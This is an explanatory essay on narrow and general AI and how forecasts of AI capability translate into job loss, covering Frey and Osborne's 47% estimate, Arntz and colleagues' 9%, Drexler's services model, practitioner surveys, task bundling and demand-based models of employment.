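# Narrow AI, general AI and the prediction of job loss

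## Narrow AI, general AI and the steps from capability to lost jobs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things people otherwise do by thinking. People have long asked whether such machines will leave them without work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nils Nilsson (1984) described two opposing answers, one of which held that AI differs little from the engineering behind earlier automation. Many newer forecasts of job loss start from a predicted year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. A forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year, is called an AI timeline.

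Suppose one person expects general AI in five years and another in thirty. What each should expect to happen to jobs, and when, depends on what they mean by general AI and on several things that must happen between a machine becoming able to do a task and a worker losing a job.

### What "narrow" and "general" mean

Narrow AI, or task-specific AI, is a system built or trained to do one kind of task, such as reading X-rays or driving. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two IBM machines as examples. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could not apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, but adapting its technology to call-centre support would have required significant reprogramming and people to score the relevant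 data. Needing this kind of human rework is the usual sign that a system is narrow. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers the rule of thumb that a person has to reconfigure a narrow system when its context changes even a little.

The term AGI was connected with work from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that people could use in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001.

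The best-known definition of AGI today comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone who uses this definition and expects AGI in 2031 has already assumed that machines will do most paid work better than people that year. It follows, without any further prediction, that such machines could replace workers. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes this inference explicit, stating that AGI will "by definition" perform any cognitive task at or above human level, so many of the skills that the market has valued in recent decades would become largely obsolete.

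The charter definition does not settle which tasks qualify or how much "most" is, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND. It also leaves out price. AI Impacts (2014), a group that studies the future of AI, distinguished human-level AI "at any cost" from human-level AI "at human cost", and considered the second kind the relevant one for job displacement. In its later surveys, the group asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which has to be both better and cheaper than human workers. In the same charter, OpenAI predicted broad societal impact before AGI. The company's newer statement of principles, Altman (2026), *Our principles*, keeps AGI in the mission but does not define it.

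Other definitions deliberately leave out the economy. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it with adapted versions of human psychological tests. They call their target "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. So two people who forecast "AGI in 2031" may be making different claims, one about paid work and the other about memory, reasoning and perception.

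In 2005 Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" that gauges progress towards human-level AI without setting a single threshold. It measures "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed by machines" (the passage is quoted at length in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*). His 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, show 22 of these ordinary jobs from an American list of more than 1,500, including receptionist, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counsellor. According to a footnote in *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nilsson was content to test whether people had the capability to automate the jobs, whether or not employers actually did so, partly because many present-day jobs would probably vanish anyway, as making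 buggy whips did.

The employment test has the advantage of being a sliding scale, and it includes physical work, which the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues exclude. Its weakness as a guide to job loss is that a plain count of job titles gives geographers the same weight as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. The fraction could also rise a long way through hundreds of separate narrow systems, none of them general. Nilsson himself argued against that route in a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, because he wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that could learn any job.

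### Why the systems of 2026 fit neither label well

Most of the AI that people now encounter at work runs on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, though not necessarily all of them as well as people can. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. One of the report's examples is a company that builds its own customer-service chatbot on another company's general-purpose model. The chatbot is a narrow product, but the model behind it can also write code or summarise a contract.

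"Task-specific AI" therefore describes many products fairly well, but not the technology inside them. Engineers would have had to rebuild much of Watson to use it in a call centre. A firm can often move a general-purpose model from billing questions to delivery questions by changing the model's instructions, the documents it can look up and the software it can operate. Products for unrelated occupations can also improve in the same month because they share a model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application built on it.

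These models do not match people evenly either, and researchers call their abilities "jagged". In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that models performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that a model with such a profile fails the well-educated-adult standard, because that standard requires parity across the whole range of abilities. Lists of failures go out of date quickly, though. GPT-4, the 2023 model, scored zero on both storing memories and reasoning about novel problems, while GPT-5 scored seven out of ten on the latter.

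Some researchers treat generality as a matter of degree. An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind sorted systems by skill and by breadth, but allowed only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the Go-playing program AlphaGo as the scheme's example of a "virtuoso" narrow system. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way division and proposed five levels. Degrees of generality seem more useful for forecasting job loss, because an employer who wants a machine to settle refund requests only needs to know whether it is general enough for that task.

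### From a possible task to a lost job

Customer support is a convenient occupation for tracing the steps from AI capability to lost jobs, because firms already use AI in it and the job divides into recognisable tasks. A support agent confirms who the customer is, works out what has gone wrong, looks up the company's policy, updates the account, and occasionally decides to make an exception to a rule.

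The chain begins when a machine can do one of these tasks, perhaps only in a demonstration. For example, a model reads an angry message about a late parcel, finds the right policy and writes a correct reply. Most people mean this when they say AI is "able to" do support work.

To replace its support staff with AI, a firm needs thousands of correct replies a day for less than it pays those staff. Models still produce false statements that sound confident, and a wrong promise about a refund costs money, so the firm may have to pay people to check the replies. Cost can delay automation even where AI is able to do the work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) lists two relevant predictions by the consultancy Gartner among its references. In 2025 Gartner predicted that AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer-service issues without human help by 2029. In January 2026 it predicted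 that by 2030 the cost of each issue resolved by generative AI would exceed the cost of offshore human agents. Both could come true, in which case a company with a support centre in Manila would have little reason to buy AI agents, even if they could resolve most common issues.

Adoption comes next, and it also takes time because the firm has to connect the model to its order database, decide which refunds it may approve and satisfy its lawyers. The diffusion lag is the time between a capability existing and its wide use in workplaces, and it varies widely between firms. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats within a month of launch. Scores on tests of cognitive ability are a weak guide to this stage, and Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating a system in its actual workflow to predict economic effects.

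The firm then reorganises the work, and the share of tasks a machine takes over can differ widely from the share of labour it saves. For example, an imaginary support desk handles 10,000 contacts a week. Six thousand are simple and take five minutes each, or 500 hours in total. The other 4,000 are difficult and take fifteen minutes each, or 1,000 hours. A machine that settles every simple contact automates 60% of the contacts but removes only a third of the hours. If the new service is so easy to reach that difficult contacts rise by a quarter, staff still work 1,250 hours, and the saving falls to a sixth. The difficult contacts may also include a bottleneck task, one that machines cannot yet do and that the rest of the work depends on, such as judging whether a distressed caller is telling the truth about a stolen card.

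Whether the firm ends up with fewer agents depends on what it does with the saved hours. Bengio and colleagues write that higher productivity can raise employment if demand for the output grows at least as fast, but that firms may cut jobs or pay if demand grows more slowly. A firm can also misjudge how many agents it needs. In 2025 *The Independent* reported that Klarna's AI had replaced 700 workers and that the company wanted some of them back to improve its service. The firm can shrink its support department without dismissing anyone, by not replacing agents who leave.

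The last step happens outside the firm, when call-centre agents who have lost their jobs look for other work. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that even if total demand for workers does not fall, displacement can cause unemployment when the labour market fails to match people with new jobs quickly enough. A former agent in a city with many employers is more likely to find work than one in a town that depends on a single call centre.

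An AI timeline dates the beginning of this chain and very little else. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and the start of measurable effects on society. AI researchers usually forecast the capability, while economists usually forecast the effects. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. Definitions that include cost, as high-level machine intelligence does, reach one step further along and stop there. A rough sum shows what is missing:

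*date of job loss = date the task becomes possible + time until it is reliable and cheap + time until firms adopt it + time until they reorganise and need fewer people*

For the two people with timelines of five and thirty years, the sum depends on the job. If a job needs nothing like general AI, the first term may already be in the past, and their disagreement about AGI has no direct bearing on when that job is lost. Their forecasts for a job that does need general AI differ by the full twenty-five years if they agree about the delays, but they may well not. Sarma and colleagues raise the possibility that sufficiently capable AI would help with its own deployment and so shorten those delays.

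### Exposure, displacement and unemployment

Much confusion about AI and jobs comes from treating different measurements as the same. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. That estimate includes jobs in which AI would help the worker, so it is not a forecast of job losses. Task automation is narrower and means that a machine does a task instead of a person. Even then, the effect on jobs and pay depends on which tasks are automated. Research that Bengio and colleagues summarise found that automating the more expert tasks in an occupation tends to open it to more people at lower pay, while automating the novice tasks tends to raise pay and reduce the number of jobs. Answering simple refund questions looks like a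 novice task, so automating it would probably lead to fewer, better-paid support agents.

Displacement means that workers lose work, or that employers do not hire them, because machines do the tasks. It need not show up in the unemployment rate, which is the share of the labour force (everyone who is working or looking for work) that is out of work and looking. The labour-force participation rate is the labour force as a share of all adults. For example, a town might have 1,000 adults, of whom 600 work and 30 are looking for work, and its call centre might replace 20 agents with a chatbot.

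| What the 20 agents do next | Working | Looking for work | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chatbot | 600 | 30 | 4.8% | 63% |
| All find other jobs | 600 | 30 | 4.8% | 63% |
| All look and find nothing | 580 | 50 | 7.9% | 63% |
| All stop looking | 580 | 30 | 4.9% | 61% |

The chatbot displaces 20 agents in every case. Unemployment jumps only if they keep searching without success. If they give up, retire early or go back to college, the unemployment rate hardly moves, and the loss appears as lower labour-force participation. None of these figures shows whether the agents who found other jobs took a pay cut. If a school-leaver whom the call centre would have hired stays in education instead, no layoff is recorded.

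### Three views of the order of events

People who share all these definitions still disagree about what will happen. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) traces the disagreement among economists largely to what they expect about the speed of AI progress, the amount of labour that general-purpose AI could automate, and the pace at which automation would play out in the economy. Different expectations on these points lead to three views of how job loss relates to general AI:

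- Task-specific systems, including single-purpose products that run on general-purpose models, will displace many workers well before general AI exists.
- Most jobs contain something that only general AI will be able to do, so mass displacement will wait for general AI and then come quickly.
- Jobs will disappear slowly even after general AI arrives, because firms, laws and customers take years to change.

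## The view that task-specific systems will displace many workers well before general AI

People who expect job loss well before general AI think that many jobs use only a small part of human ability, so a machine that covers that part can replace the worker. A car-park attendant, for example, can probably cook, follow a film and find the way around an unfamiliar town, but the job uses almost none of this. A barrier that reads number plates and takes card payments can do the work the attendant is paid for, even though it can do nothing else.

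The weak version of this view is that some occupations will shrink before general AI exists, which could happen even if total employment rises. The strong version is that task-specific systems will displace workers on a mass scale across much of the economy, without general AI. For that to happen, machines would have to take over most of the work in many jobs, and the people who lost those jobs would need to have few others to go to.

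### The AI fallacy

In *The Future of the Professions* (2018), the economist Daniel Susskind and the legal technology specialist Richard Susskind argue that a job is not safe from automation just because it takes judgement or intuition. People often assume that it is, and the Susskinds say this reasoning contains a mistake they once made themselves. In the 1980s they worked on expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as explicit rules. Their program, released in 1988, advised people on a British law about how long they have to bring certain legal claims. They built it by interviewing the leading expert on that law, Phillip Capper, and turning his explanations into rules. They assumed that every expert machine would need such explanations, so world-class chess looked impossible to automate, because a player like Garry Kasparov could offer a few tips but would otherwise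 appeal to gut reaction and experience.

Then Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player explores about a hundred in a turn, and it no longer mattered that Kasparov could not explain his play. The Susskinds had assumed that a machine can match an expert only by copying how the expert thinks, and they now call this assumption the "AI fallacy". Their medical example is a Stanford University system that judges whether a skin lesion is cancerous by comparing a photograph of it with 129,450 past cases, and is about as accurate as leading dermatologists. The Susskinds argue that patients ask doctors for judgement because they are uncertain, so asking whether a machine can handle that uncertainty better than a doctor can is more useful than asking whether it can exercise judgement.

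This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a machine can't do a task because people do it by intuition. It does not show that an alternative method exists for every task, or how long engineers will take to find one. It also concerns tasks rather than whole jobs, a distinction the Susskinds are careful to make. They write that entire jobs do not disappear in an instant, and in the medium run they expect professionals to move to new roles rather than face mass unemployment. They expect machines to replace traditional professionals on a large scale only in the long run. In Legal Futures' *Susskind*, Richard Susskind calls short-term claims about AI in law "hugely exaggerated" but expects a very different world in the 2030s and 2040s.

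Daniel Susskind has since taken the argument closer to the strong claim. His lecture *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (Susskind, 2026) lists three tasks that leading economists until fairly recently thought machines could not readily do: driving a car, making a medical diagnosis and identifying a bird from a brief glimpse. Machines can now do all three. Economists had treated such tasks as a refuge for workers displaced elsewhere. Susskind concludes that they should stop looking for fixed limits and assume continuing "task encroachment". If he is right, displaced workers cannot count on any kind of task remaining beyond machines. But he describes the encroachment as gradual, which would give people time to retrain or retire.

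### Martin Ford and predictable work

Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued for something close to the strong claim in his 2015 book *Rise of the Robots*. He argued that a computer can take a person's job by doing only the things the employer pays for, without reproducing the person's whole mind. Ford thought "routine" was too narrow a word for the work at risk and preferred "predictable". He suggested asking whether someone else could learn the job by studying a detailed record of everything the present worker has done. If so, a learning algorithm with the same record might one day do much of the job. By this test, a lot of work done by graduates is at risk, including a good deal of report writing and document review.

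This supports only the weak claim, since workers in predictable jobs might find others. When machines took over farm work, people moved into factories and later into services. Ford's case for mass displacement depends on information technology being different. He argued that it spreads through every industry at about the same time, and that the new industries it creates employ relatively few people. This prediction about where future jobs will come from could be wrong even if he is right about what algorithms can learn.

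### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Neither argument includes a numerical estimate. Frey and Osborne (2013) made the best-known one in *The Future of Employment*, which put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation, meaning automation with computer-controlled equipment. After a workshop with engineers at Oxford University, they identified three "engineering bottlenecks", or areas where machines still could not do the work: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. They argued that almost any task outside these areas was already largely automatable, given enough data.

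Next, with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing those whose labels they were most confident about. They read the task descriptions in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job if enough data were available. They scored an occupation 1 if they thought all of its tasks were automatable, and 0 otherwise.

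They then needed a way to extend these labels to the other 632 occupations. O\*NET rates every occupation on many scales, and they picked nine that matched the bottlenecks:

- For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job involves cramped spaces.
- For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- For social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

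On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery a high one.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from labelled examples, looked for the relationship between the nine ratings and the 70 labels. It gives each occupation a score *f* and converts the score into a probability:

*P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^−f)*

A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. The model is a Gaussian process, which allows the ratings to interact, so dexterity, for example, might matter only in jobs that need little originality. Its estimate falls back towards 50% for an occupation very unlike any of the labelled ones.

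To check the method, they trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. It scored nearly 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had not, it ranked the first as more likely to be automatable about nine times in ten. Their judgements therefore followed a consistent pattern in the ratings, but they could not test whether those judgements were correct because they had no record of fully automated occupations for comparison.

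Finally, they applied the classifier to all 702 occupations, which covered 138 million jobs, and totalled the jobs at each level of risk. Occupations with a probability above 70% held 47% of the jobs, those between 30% and 70% held 19%, and those below 30% held 33%. The high-risk group included most transport and logistics workers, most office support staff and many production workers. It also included cashiers and telemarketers, who deal with people all day but do not need much social intelligence. Paralegals were in the high-risk group too, although lawyers were at low risk.

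These results fit poorly with the Susskinds' view of the professions. Los Angeles Review of Books' *Automating the Professions* accuses them of cherry-picking Frey and Osborne's study, which rated surgeons, teachers, clergy and many other professionals as low risk. The Susskinds could answer that those ratings depend on bottlenecks to automation identified in 2013. Frey and Osborne thought that occupations requiring a high degree of creative intelligence, such as mathematics, were unlikely to be automated in the coming decades. That part of the forecast has held up poorly, because general-purpose models now write, program and do mathematics at a high level. But this progress came from broadly trained models, so it is weak evidence for a view about task-specific systems.

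### What the 47% said about dates

Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs could be automated, and wrote that the high-risk occupations were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, and they named cheap labour, regulation and public resistance as reasons for delay. Many people nevertheless remember the study as a forecast that half of all jobs would vanish by about 2033.

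*The Future of Employment* suggests that its probabilities of automation could serve as a rough timeline. A first wave would automate the high-risk occupations, followed by a "technological plateau" while engineers worked on perception and dexterity. A second wave would depend on progress in creative and social intelligence. The first wave would not require general AI. If employers automated every high-risk job and the workers found no others, the result would easily satisfy the strong claim. The study presents the automation of those jobs as possible but does not examine whether the workers would find new ones.

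### Why another team got 9%

Three years later, in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) estimated that 9% of US jobs were at high risk. The average across the 21 mostly rich countries they studied was also 9%, with national figures from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

Arntz and colleagues reached their lower figure by starting with Frey and Osborne's own probabilities and changing the unit of analysis from the occupation to the individual worker. They also thought that Frey and Osborne had probably overestimated what machines could do, but the lower figure does not include a correction for that. An international survey of adult skills had asked people what they did at work, such as how often they sold things, worked with their hands or tried to influence others. Arntz and colleagues matched the American respondents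 to Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The survey's occupation codes were broad, so each person had several possible matches, and an iterative procedure gave the most weight to those that best fitted the person's answers. They then estimated how tasks, education and other characteristics related to the probability of automation, used this relationship to predict a probability for each worker, and counted the workers at 70% or above.

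Frey and Osborne's probabilities of automation cluster near the two ends of the scale, but the predictions for individual workers were closer to the middle, and most fell below the cut-off. This is because many people in occupations with high probabilities need group work or face-to-face contact to do their jobs. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability, but only 24% of them could do their jobs without either. For retail salespeople, the figures were 92% and 4%.

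Neither number measures job loss. The smaller one also relies on a regression, whose predictions usually vary less than the data behind them, so some of the movement towards the middle may come from the statistics rather than from differences in people's work. A count of workers above 70% is very sensitive to this, because a worker who drops from 75% to 65% leaves the high-risk group even though a machine could still do much of that person's job.

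Face-to-face contact may not protect a job at all. The British Academy's *AI, work and 'outcome-thinking'* criticises professionals who list their tasks, find many that machines cannot do, and conclude that they are safe. Customers usually want an outcome, and another process may deliver it without those tasks. A shop assistant's conversation with a customer may be hard to automate, for example, but an online shop sells the same shoes without it. Frey and Osborne make a similar point about engineering. Robots had difficulty navigating warehouses, so Kiva Systems put bar-code stickers on the floor to show them where they were. Changing the work in this way reduces the need for general ability, and it seems to deserve more attention than a list of today's tasks can give it.

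Arntz and colleagues would not treat even their 9% as a forecast of job losses. They argue that firms adopt technology slowly, that workers switch to other tasks, and that technology also creates jobs. They report an estimate, from a model of European regions, that computerisation replaced routine work but added a net 11.6 million jobs across 27 countries between 1999 and 2010. If that is roughly right, only the weak claim held in Europe during those years.

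### Drexler's many services

A supporter of the strong claim has to explain how narrow machines could cover the mixed work that most people do. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered an explanation. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task, rather than as the single agent with a mind of its own that researchers often imagined. A translation service, for example, might need deep knowledge of chemistry or history, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Other services could break up a large job and coordinate the specialised services that do the parts.

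The collection of services grows because developing AI also consists of tasks. As AI takes over more of these tasks, such as searching for better designs or testing new systems, developers can produce further services faster. Drexler's eventual system includes "the service of developing new services", so when a customer has a task that no existing service covers, the system can build one that does. The collection can then have general capability without any single service needing it. Drexler expected high-level services to come before any general agent, and thought economic disruption might arrive sooner than people expected.

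Of the arguments in this section, Drexler's best explains how task-specific systems could reach nearly all work. It is less informative about jobs, since he was writing mainly about AI safety and did not model wages, hiring or demand. Since 2019, it has also become common for firms to adapt one general-purpose model to many uses, which affects the order of events. If automating each of 100 tasks separately costs $1 billion, firms would start with the most valuable tasks and work through the rest over many years. If instead a shared model costs $90 billion and each adaptation costs $100 million, the total is the same, but firms can automate nothing until the model exists, and then all 100 tasks come within reach for another $10 billion. Real models have improved in stages, so the jump is less abrupt than this. Still, the more AI services depend on a common model, the less reason there is to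 expect narrow systems to spread for a long time while general ability remains far away.

Drexler's picture also makes the strong claim depend partly on how AGI is defined. Suppose that in 2040 thousands of coordinated services do most paid work better than people. Many would say that AGI had arrived under OpenAI's charter definition, which concerns economically valuable work. Someone who reserves the term for a single system with a broad human-like mind could look at the same labour market and say that mass displacement had happened without AGI.

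### What AI practitioners expected

Drexler's distinction between many narrow systems and one broad system shaped a survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In summer 2018, they approached randomly selected people at three AI conferences: two large general meetings in Stockholm and one in Prague on human-level AI. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from the Prague group.

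The survey avoided the term AGI. It asked about "human tasks", defined as all the unique tasks that people are currently paid to do, and when AI could feasibly do a given percentage of them at least as well as a typical human. For narrow AI, the question was when AI systems could do this collectively. For a "broadly capable" system, a single algorithm had to be usable for a wide variety of tasks. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

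| Share of human tasks | Kind of AI | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Many systems together | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% | Many systems together | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | One broadly capable system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% | Many systems together | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% | One broadly capable system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The middle column gives a date of about 2028 for AI to be able to do half of all human tasks. For 90% of tasks, it gives about 2043 for many systems together and around 2050 for one broad system. For 99%, both dates are about 2068, though another way of combining the answers gives a gap of six years. So the practitioners expected AI to be able to do a great deal of work long before one system could do nearly all of it, but narrow systems led by only 7.5 years at 90% and by little or nothing at 99%. Some lead follows from the questions themselves,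 because if one broad system can do 90% of tasks, AI systems collectively can too, so the collective date should never be later.

These dates deserve caution because individual estimates covered the whole possible range, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought made them of little value for quantitative forecasting. People from the Prague conference gave significantly earlier dates, and 15 respondents gave at least one answer that amounted to "never". In a separate question, the survey's respondents estimated that existing AI could do 21.5% of human tasks, and that this would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The last figure is somewhat higher than the 50% of tasks to which they gave an even chance in ten years. The published figures are also inconsistent, since the abstract of the journal version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020), puts a 10% chance of automating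 99% of tasks at 15 years, while the earlier version puts it at 25 or 30.

The journal version's title also goes further than the survey questions, which were about what would be feasible, and the 2019 paper explicitly draws no conclusions about economic impact. How many workers lose their jobs when machines can do half of all tasks depends partly on how those tasks are distributed. For example, ten workers might have ten tasks each, and machines might be able to do 50 of the 100. If those 50 tasks make up five complete jobs, five workers are no longer needed. If each worker has five of them, the number of fully automatable jobs is zero. But the employer could still give the remaining 50 tasks to five workers and dismiss the others, provided that the tasks can be regrouped and cheaper output does not bring in enough new customers to keep all ten busy.

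## The view that mass displacement waits for general AI and then comes quickly

People who expect mass displacement to wait for general AI think a job is usually a bundle of tasks that one person has to do together. They argue that a machine that does half of those tasks becomes the worker's tool, and the other half becomes more valuable. Only a system that can do all of the tasks replaces the worker. An employer could give ten workers' remaining tasks to five of them and dismiss the other five only if those tasks separated cleanly from the ones machines do, and on this view they usually don't.

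This explains why job losses might be delayed, but not why they would then come quickly. Automating each job could require a different ability that machines lack, and engineers could develop those abilities one by one over fifty years. Losses would come quickly only if automating many jobs depended on the same missing ability, such as learning a job by doing it or carrying a plan through when circumstances change. Nearly every job needs these two abilities, and a machine that had them would be close to what most people mean by general AI.

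### Why firms buy the whole bundle

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano calls a job a weak bundle of tasks if a firm can cheaply separate one task from the rest, and a strong bundle if it can't. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and the number of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who stayed moved to planning expensive trips, and their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano also points to accountants, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 94% probability of automation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of accountants to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. These are projections, so they show only that official forecasters share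 Garicano's expectation.

A bundle can be strong because nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a simple fault may uncover a serious problem with the account. A customer-service company in Hangzhou had used a specialised model for two years and still needed human agents. One of its managers explained that constantly switching between the machine and a person would cost too much. Doing one task can also improve another. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better. And clients, banks and regulators want a person who is answerable if the work goes wrong.

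That last reason fits the view less well than the others, since making a machine more capable does not make it answerable in court. Garicano accepts only the first half of the argument. He expects strong bundles to protect many jobs, and he expects people to keep the authority to settle disputes inside firms until legal institutions exist that could give AI that standing. He therefore rejects the prediction of mass unemployment, at least for rich countries that can pay for the transition, even if the technology improves as fast as the heads of AI companies predict. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by Garicano, Li and Wu, develops the idea of weak and strong bundles in a formal model of a job with two tasks.

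There is some evidence that the arrangement of tasks matters as well as their number. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found that the steps AI carries out tend to be next to each other in a workflow. Workers hand over fewer of the steps AI could do when those steps are scattered among others. This would make sense if each handover between person and machine creates extra work.

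### How demand decides whether partial automation costs jobs

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if machines do 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might instead have less work, so that clients need fewer of them. A short calculation shows when each outcome follows.

Suppose machines take over a share *a* of the labour in a product at no cost. Each unit then needs only 1 − *a* times as much labour as before. If labour is the only cost, wages are fixed and the price follows the cost, the price also falls to 1 − *a* times its old level. How much more people buy depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price. Sales become (1 − *a*)^(−*e*) times their old level. Multiplying sales by the labour in each unit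 gives employment:

*new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − a) × (1 − a)^(−e) = (1 − a)^(1 − e)*

| Share of the labour automated | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 3.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

When machines do 90% of the work, an occupation of 1,000 people would shrink to about 320 in the middle column and grow to about 3,160 in the right-hand one. An elasticity of 1, at which employment doesn't change, separates the two outcomes. As Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, if a lower price raises sales more than proportionally, firms need more workers even though each produces more.

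The bottom row corresponds to general AI. With an elasticity of 1.5, employment in the formula rises without limit as the automated share approaches 100%. At exactly 100%, firms need no workers, however much they produce. An occupation could therefore grow for years as machines took over most of its tasks, then disappear when they took over the rest.

Much of that growth depends on machines costing nothing. If machine work instead costs a fifth as much as the labour it replaces, automating 90% of the work lowers the price to 28% of its old level rather than 10%. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales grow to 6.7 times what they were, but each unit needs only a tenth of the labour, so about a third of the jobs go. Other costs, such as rent and materials, have a similar effect. If the machines are free but wages make up only half the original cost, the price falls only to 55% and three-quarters of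 the jobs go.

The assumption of fixed wages leaves out changes in pay. A firm that wants three times as many lawyers will have to pay them more, which raises the price of its services and limits hiring, while lower pay could save some jobs in a shrinking occupation. Prices may not fall with costs, because a firm with few competitors can keep the savings as profit, and its customers then have no reason to buy more. The elasticity also probably does not stay the same as the price falls. People might buy twice as much tax advice at half the price, but few have a use for thirty times as much at a tenth of the price.

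### The O-ring model

The demand formula treats the quality of the work as fixed. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies what happens when partial automation improves it. The model is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The economist Michael Kremer used that accident in 1993 to illustrate work in which one bad step ruins the whole product. The overall quality of such work is the quality of each task multiplied together, so it is zero if any task's quality is zero.

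Suppose a worker has *h* hours to divide among *n* tasks and produces quality *p* per hour spent on a task. Splitting the time equally gives an output of (*ph*/*n*)^*n*. If machines of quality *θ* take over *k* of the tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over those that remain:

*output = θ^k × (ph / (n − k))^(n − k)*

An event planner, for example, might spend two hours each on the venue, the budget, the speakers and the client, and do each task with a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Software takes over the budget but does it only half as well. The planner now has two hours and forty minutes for each of the other tasks, which raises their quality to 1.33. Output rises to 0.5 × 1.33³, or about 1.19, despite the worse budget. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism, and it can raise the worker's pay.

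Now suppose machines handle the venue, the budget and the speakers at a quality of 1. The planner spends all eight hours on the client and reaches a quality of 4, so output is 4. Replacing the planner with a machine that handled the client as well as the planner originally did would cut output by three-quarters. To replace the planner without losing output, a machine has to match someone who works on the client all day, so the standard for the last task rises as machines take over the others.

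In the model, change can also be sudden because automating one task alters the return from automating the next. Firms may therefore adopt several tools at once, even if each tool has been improving smoothly. Imas adds that a firm that spends $10 million to automate a task saves little if nineteen other tasks still need the worker, but saves the whole wage if that task is the only one left. A reader commenting on Imas's essay concluded that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable and then suddenly lose that value.

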